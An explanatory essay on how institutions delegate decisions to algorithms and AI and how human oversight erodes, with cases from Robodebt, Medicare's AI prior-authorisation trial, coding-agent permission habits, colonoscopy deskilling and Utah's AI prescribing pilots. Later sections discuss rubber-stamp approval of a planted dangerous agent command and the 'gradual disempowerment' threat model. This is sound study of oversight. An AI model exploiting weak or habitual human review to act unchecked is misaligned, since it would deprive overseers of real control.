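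The scheme was supposed to raise A$1.7 billion but instead cost the government A$565.2 million, Eureka Street reports. In a similar failure in the United States, between 2013 and 2015 Michigan used its MiDAS system to automatically accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of taking improper payments, without a human checking the system's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

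### Approval for medical treatment

Many American health insurers require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment, or the insurer won't pay for it. Private plans offered through Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people, use it widely. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, write that reports of blanket denials made with AI have increased, leading to lawsuits and investigations by Congress.

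Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required advance approval for care until January 2026, when it began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. The trial covers 13 services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. Technology companies review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI.

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the US Congress's audit office, explains the procedure. Medicare will generally pay if a company approves a request, and it denies the claim if the company refuses. A licensed clinician must make the final decision on every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and they can appeal after a claim is denied. They can also treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

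It is reasonable to require a clinician for refusals but not for approvals, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain, while a wrong approval costs Medicare money. In Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved on first submission and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, so more than half of those not approved at first were approved later. Some of these may only have lacked documents, so the figures don't show how often the AI was wrong.

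The way the companies are paid works against this safeguard. They receive a share of the spending their reviews avoid. They lose their payment for a refusal if the patient wins an appeal, but keep it if she gives up. If one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and wins, the company still profits from the other nine. Companies with low scores for speed and accuracy also earn less, but only by 5 to 10 percent, according to records released by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for them. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) argues that older patients are especially likely to find appeals too difficult.

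The first study of the trial's effects appeared in October 2026. Its authors compared the use of the 13 services in the six states with their use elsewhere, before and after the trial began. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports the results:

| Service | Fall in January–March 2026 | Fall in April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
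| Steroid injections for back pain | 21% | 9% |
| Other services in the trial | 21% | 18% |

Services that the government had planned to include but left out showed no decline, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the drop. The study can't show whether patients lost treatment they needed or avoided treatment that wouldn't have helped. It also can't isolate the AI's effect, because it compares states that require approval with states that don't. Researchers would need a third group of states in which people handled the requests without AI.

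A rushed launch also contributed a lot to the trial's early problems. EFF's records include a request that went unanswered for 83 days, although the target was three. The Ohio contractor told the government that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which the government warned four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denial. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter.

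Delays can harm patients even if the treatment is eventually approved, because it can't undo the weeks they spent in pain waiting for it. In a report from Senator Cantwell's office, the University of Washington's hospitals said that approvals that used to take one to three days were taking 15 to 20, and that almost 100 patients were waiting for back injections.

### What citizens accept

People seem fairly comfortable with algorithms in government when pollsters describe them in general terms. Most Americans in Kennedy and colleagues' survey, for example, accepted some role for AI in looking for benefit fraud. That answer covers a program that passes suspicious cases to an official, but it could also cover one that sends out debt notices by itself, which the same person might strongly oppose.

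The main difference between Robodebt and the Medicare trial may be a hearing and a human with the final say, which made algorithmic decisions seem fairer in Chen and colleagues' court experiments. Robodebt issued debts without first providing either. The Medicare trial has clinicians and appeals, but even a cursory human review reassured people in those experiments, so public acceptance is poor evidence that a safeguard works.

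Acceptance also depends on whether people know that an algorithm is involved, as it did with doctors who used AI. An agency that doesn't mention its software may receive fewer complaints, but that doesn't mean people who are unaware of the software have consented to it.

It can also be hard to tell whether people object to the algorithm or to what the institution is doing with it. Nearly three-quarters of respondents in a poll reported by KFF Health News called prior authorisation a major problem, but they were judging the practice in general, which existed long before AI. A patient who has waited three weeks for an injection may not care whether a person or a program caused the delay.

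People who can't opt out of a system can still oppose it through courts and elections. Robodebt's victims sued and ended the use of income averaging, and the Medicare trial has become a political dispute. Hanson reports that the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal, while a House committee approved a bill to cut off the trial's funding. The temporary law that keeps the trial running expires on December 11, 2026. Both are slow ways to withdraw consent, and they work better for large groups than for one person who received a wrong decision.

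### Why institutions chose these decisions

The number of cases and the cost of staff seem to explain institutions' choices better than the expected-loss benchmark. Robodebt covered hundreds of thousands of people and was expected to bring in A$1.7 billion. In the courts, where a mistake can cost someone years of freedom, judges use the algorithm's score only as advice. That fits the common-sense rule about stakes, but a judge has to be present at a hearing anyway, so replacing her judgment with a score would save little.

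The Medicare trial fits the benchmark somewhat better. Patients can wait a few weeks for most of its first 13 services, but a planning document among EFF's records lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. The same delay would do far more lasting damage in some of those cases, and it would be a mistake to extend the system to them just because it had saved money on back injections.

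Cost can still be a good reason to use an algorithm. GAO cites a 2016 finding that people manually review less than 1 percent of Medicare claims, so for most claims the realistic alternative to a program is no review at all. The USC Schaeffer Center notes that prior authorisation could steer patients away from unnecessary treatments and reduce wasteful spending. Having a human official decide doesn't guarantee fairness either. Judges became stricter before elections, treated Black and white defendants differently when they had the same score, and mostly made poor choices when they overruled an algorithm.

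A formula gives the same answer to everyone with the same data, which removes some of these inconsistencies and makes others easier to find. But Robodebt was also consistent, so one bad assumption could produce hundreds of thousands of invalid debts. The benchmark implies that a system that handles so many cases needs more testing before it starts, even if each case is small. Officials could have compared the averaged figures with people's payslips in a sample of old cases. If that had cost A$1 million, it would have been less than 0.1% of the value of the debts the scheme raised.

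Institutions have little incentive to run such tests because they expect to keep the savings while others bear most of the losses from errors. Australia's government paid for much of the harm only after years of litigation and a change of government. Faster compensation would give an agency a reason to count those losses before it switches the program on.

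## How human oversight weakens over time

An organisation that delegates a decision to a program usually keeps someone to check the results, at least at first. That person may not still be checking properly a year later. Suppose a company buys a program to handle its suppliers' invoices. It could lose its human check in five steps:

1. The program starts with a minor task, sorting invoices by supplier, and does it well.
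2. The company lets it prepare payments. A clerk compares each payment with the invoice, finds almost nothing wrong, and begins to skim.
3. The clerk approves payments in batches, and later looks at only one in 20.
4. Three of the four clerks leave and the company doesn't replace them. The one who remains hasn't worked through a disputed invoice for two years.
5. After an update, the program starts making mistakes. To go back to full checks, the company would have to hire and train three people while unpaid invoices piled up.

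Each step can look sensible when the company takes it. The company can easily correct a single wrong payment by asking the supplier for the money back, but taking back the delegated work is much harder because the people who used to do it have gone.

### How long a rational reviewer would keep checking

Even a perfectly rational clerk would check less over time. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A check takes $5 of her time and a wrong payment costs $1,000, so she checks as long as she expects an unchecked payment to lose at least $5 on average. She has to estimate the program's error rate from its record. If she starts out thinking that every error rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, her estimate after n payments without a mistake is

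1 / (n + 2).

After 8 clean payments, she estimates the error rate at 10 percent, so leaving a payment unchecked would cost $100 on average. After 98, her estimate is 1 percent and the average cost is $10. After 198, her estimate is 0.5 percent and the average cost is $5, the same as the cost of a check. She stops checking after one more clean payment.

However, a program that gets 1.5 percent of payments wrong still has about a 5 percent chance of handling 199 in a row without a mistake. Each unchecked payment would then lose $15 on average, three times the price of a check. If a mistake cost $100,000, she would check 19,999 clean payments before stopping, and the program could still have an error rate of about 0.015 percent, which again means an average loss of $15 a payment. So it can be reasonable to relax checks even on serious decisions, if the clean record is long enough.

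The bigger problem is that she learns nothing from payments she doesn't check. Her estimate of the error rate stays at 0.5 percent even if an update raises the true rate to 5 percent. She could instead keep checking one payment in ten, at an average cost of 50 cents a payment. If the error rate were 1.5 percent, she would find a mistake about once every 667 payments, and by then about nine others would have gone undetected, at a cost of $9,000. Without the sample, the losses would continue until someone noticed them another way.

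The model also assumes that she catches every mistake she looks at. If she catches only one in seven, 199 payments that look clean could hide an error rate of about 10 percent, or $100 a payment. Careless checking makes the program look reliable, which seems to justify even less checking.

### Why attention drifts

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less carefully because it has usually been right. Psychologists studied it in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found that complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. People also follow wrong advice from automated aids, or miss problems the aids don't flag, and training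 and instructions don't prevent this either.

These findings suggest that complacency is more a way of dividing limited attention than a form of laziness. A busy clerk looks where she expects to find problems. Companies usually delegate to free up staff for other work, but people check badly when they have other work to do.

Newer research on medical imaging has found similar effects. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when an AI was helping to spot growths. It also cites an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected help from a computer.

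### Approving what a coding agent does

AI coding agents provide unusually detailed records of how people supervise a program, because they can ask a programmer for permission many times an hour. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked before each action by default. In early 2026 Anthropic published a study of how its users' habits change, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, a figure The Decoder also reports. The share rises to more than 40 percent among people who have completed about 750 sessions.

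Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to stop approving every action and instead step in when something looks wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise, but only if they are watching and the mistake is visible. Anthropic notes that some users may have just changed a default setting they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

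Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence of how well people check. It reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests concern routine commands that a careful person would also approve, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

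The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Even early in a session, more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command.

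Testers might have been more careful with their own projects than in a study environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. But when the agent presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. People may pay more attention to one substantial question than to many small ones. They may also reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, which is easier to see than whether a command is dangerous.

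*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real conversations with coding agents, also found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after 50.2 percent of prompts. They objected about as often when they left all the coding to the agent. Yet the code from sessions where the agent did all the coding introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. People who leave all the coding to an agent may be less experienced programmers, so the agent may not be the whole cause. But users can object often and still miss security flaws, because these flaws don't show on the screen the way a broken button does.

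More supervision isn't necessarily more effective. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who considered monitoring an agent and dealing with its interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. The demands may have worn them down, or people who struggle to understand the code may find supervision harder.

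The survey also asked what would make developers give an agent more autonomy. In 34 percent of answers, they wanted limits, such as permissions and approval at certain points, and in 19 percent they wanted ways to contain or undo mistakes. One developer wanted a guarantee that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that reversibility affects willingness to delegate, although it is based on stated wishes and most answers didn't mention reversibility.

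### Colonoscopy after the AI arrives

A person who rarely does a task unaided may get worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

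Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, so it would be surprising if they had lost the skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and focused without it, which would mean that their attention declined more than their ability.

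However, the AI may not be the cause. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors could have influenced the findings.

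The colonoscopies done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, also below the 28.4 percent before AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. Heavier workloads or different patients could explain why detection was lower both with and without AI. But the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised detection. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed the less dangerous growths.

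*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only this one study. A Norwegian trial then reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

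| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about 5 percentage points, close to the Polish result. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and if they mostly ignored the AI, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

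Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that wanted to give up AI for good, but it would be less reassuring for patients who come on a day when the AI is out of order. Neither study included doctors who had never learned to work without AI, and they might find it much harder to manage without it.

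### Planned relaxation in Utah

Oversight can also loosen by design. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and only to adults. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

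| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100, over at least four weeks | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500, over at least eight weeks | The AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

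To move to the next stage, Nolla must treat enough patients, doctors must agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time, there must be no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. If a serious adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

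These conditions are much better than a clerk's growing confidence, but 100 patients is a small sample. If doctors agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 11 percent. Two doctors also approve every prescription in the first stage, so a clean safety record partly reflects their work.

The monthly sample has a similar weakness. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 were wrong, a 10 percent sample would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all 10. That risk is tolerable for acne creams, since most mistakes would do little lasting harm, but not for heart drugs. Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

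Utah has already moved from simpler tasks to harder ones. An earlier pilot lets an AI from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's AI office says it started with refills because the task is narrow. Nolla's medical adviser now hopes to treat patients from age 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and flu, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Each extension would need the state's agreement.

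Doctors have objected to how the state made those decisions. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the Doctronic pilot to stop immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has a working group that gives the AI office feedback on new proposals.

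Early results from Doctronic show that meeting a safety target can depend on who checks the AI's decisions. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the AI's prescription renewals, and with 97 percent after a second doctor's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. Under a 95 percent target like Nolla's, the program would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

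Utah has also made Doctronic's conditions stricter. The AI could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. This is a clear improvement, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is little evidence that the AI will do well with antidepressants.

Utah can end either pilot at any time, and patients can still see an ordinary doctor, so the delegation is easy to reverse for now. It could become harder to reverse if the state came to rely on AI to make up for its shortage of health workers.

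### What the law asks of the human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally bars companies and agencies from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person "solely" by automated means. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but they can then usually contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human who does very little. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision likewise counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". But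 the act also relaxed the restriction, so organisations can make more decisions automatically if they tell people, let them respond and offer human review. The rules remain stricter for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, override them, stop them and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness won't be enough. The Article 14 requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

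The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. The policies can then make a faulty system look legitimate, while the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes gets the blame for them. Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case before the system starts.

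The evidence supports much of Green's argument. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments, even minimal human review made algorithmic judges seem fair. But Green's conclusion doesn't apply equally to all human review. A person hearing an appeal examines one disputed case, and the applicant points out what went wrong, whereas a person giving routine approval sees hundreds of correct decisions. Taking people out of appeals because routine approval doesn't work would remove a safeguard that might work.

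Evidence gathered before a launch can also go out of date. An official who catches most errors in a trial may catch few after a year of error-free results, so an agency would have to keep measuring what share of errors its officials catch.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the worry from single reviewers to whole societies. The paper argues that companies, governments and culture serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to consider people's interests. Competition makes it hard to hold back, since a company that keeps its staff may lose to one that replaces them with AI.

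On this account, people could lose influence without any AI disobeying anyone or seizing power. They would still have votes and own shares, much as the invoice clerk still has an approve button, but these powers would have less effect. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in others. For example, companies that profit from AI could press for laws that favour it, and a government that taxes those companies would depend less on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent.

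One objection is that people could also use AI to defend their interests. A voter with a capable AI adviser might understand a budget better than voters do today and be harder to mislead. A second objection is that institutions have reasons to serve people besides needing their labour. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is similar to one political scientists have long made, that governments with large oil revenues are less answerable to citizens because they need fewer taxes from them. But Norway is rich in oil and still democratic, probably because its institutions were strong before it found any. So the outcome may depend on how well people secure their rights before institutions stop needing them.

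Kulveit and colleagues' argument is hard to test because nobody can observe a society that has delegated most of its work to AI. Studies of coding agents and colonoscopies can't confirm it, since they concern individuals who stopped paying attention and whom an employer could replace or retrain. The argument concerns a situation in which nobody could do that.

### Earned and unearned relaxation

A simpler reply to these worries is that people ought to check a proven system less. Passengers no longer need an operator in every lift, and nobody would be safer if a mathematician checked each sum on a calculator. Checking a reliable program also takes attention away from other things. But this reply only applies if the program has proved reliable, and a lack of complaints isn't enough to show that.

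The reviewer's ability to notice mistakes matters most. If she catches only one error in seven, a clean record is almost no evidence that there were no errors, so the organisation needs to know her catch rate. It can measure this by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. Airports routinely add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. These images also give screeners something to find, which should help them stay alert.

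The record must also cover the kind of case the program will handle unsupervised. Utah came closer to meeting this condition when it changed its rule from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. A programmer who stops reading an agent's requests after 50 harmless ones doesn't meet it, because she can learn little from those 50 about the rare command that would delete her files.

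People can also relax oversight more safely if they keep checking some decisions and check more when the program, its users or the cases change. After a major update to an invoice program, for example, its good record should count for less. The sample they check needs to be large enough to reveal small errors, especially when those errors add up across many decisions.

The people who decide to check less shouldn't be the only ones who benefit from it. If an insurer saves the cost of a reviewer while patients are harmed by wrong refusals, its decision to stop checking is weak evidence that the program is reliable. Robodebt's critics noticed its errors years before the government ended it, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

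Finally, someone must still be able to do the work without the program. The invoice company could have its remaining clerk process a batch by hand every month and compare her speed and accuracy with the year before. That costs money and may look pointless while the program is working well. But if the Polish clinics had used AI every day, nobody would have known that their doctors were finding fewer adenomas on their own.
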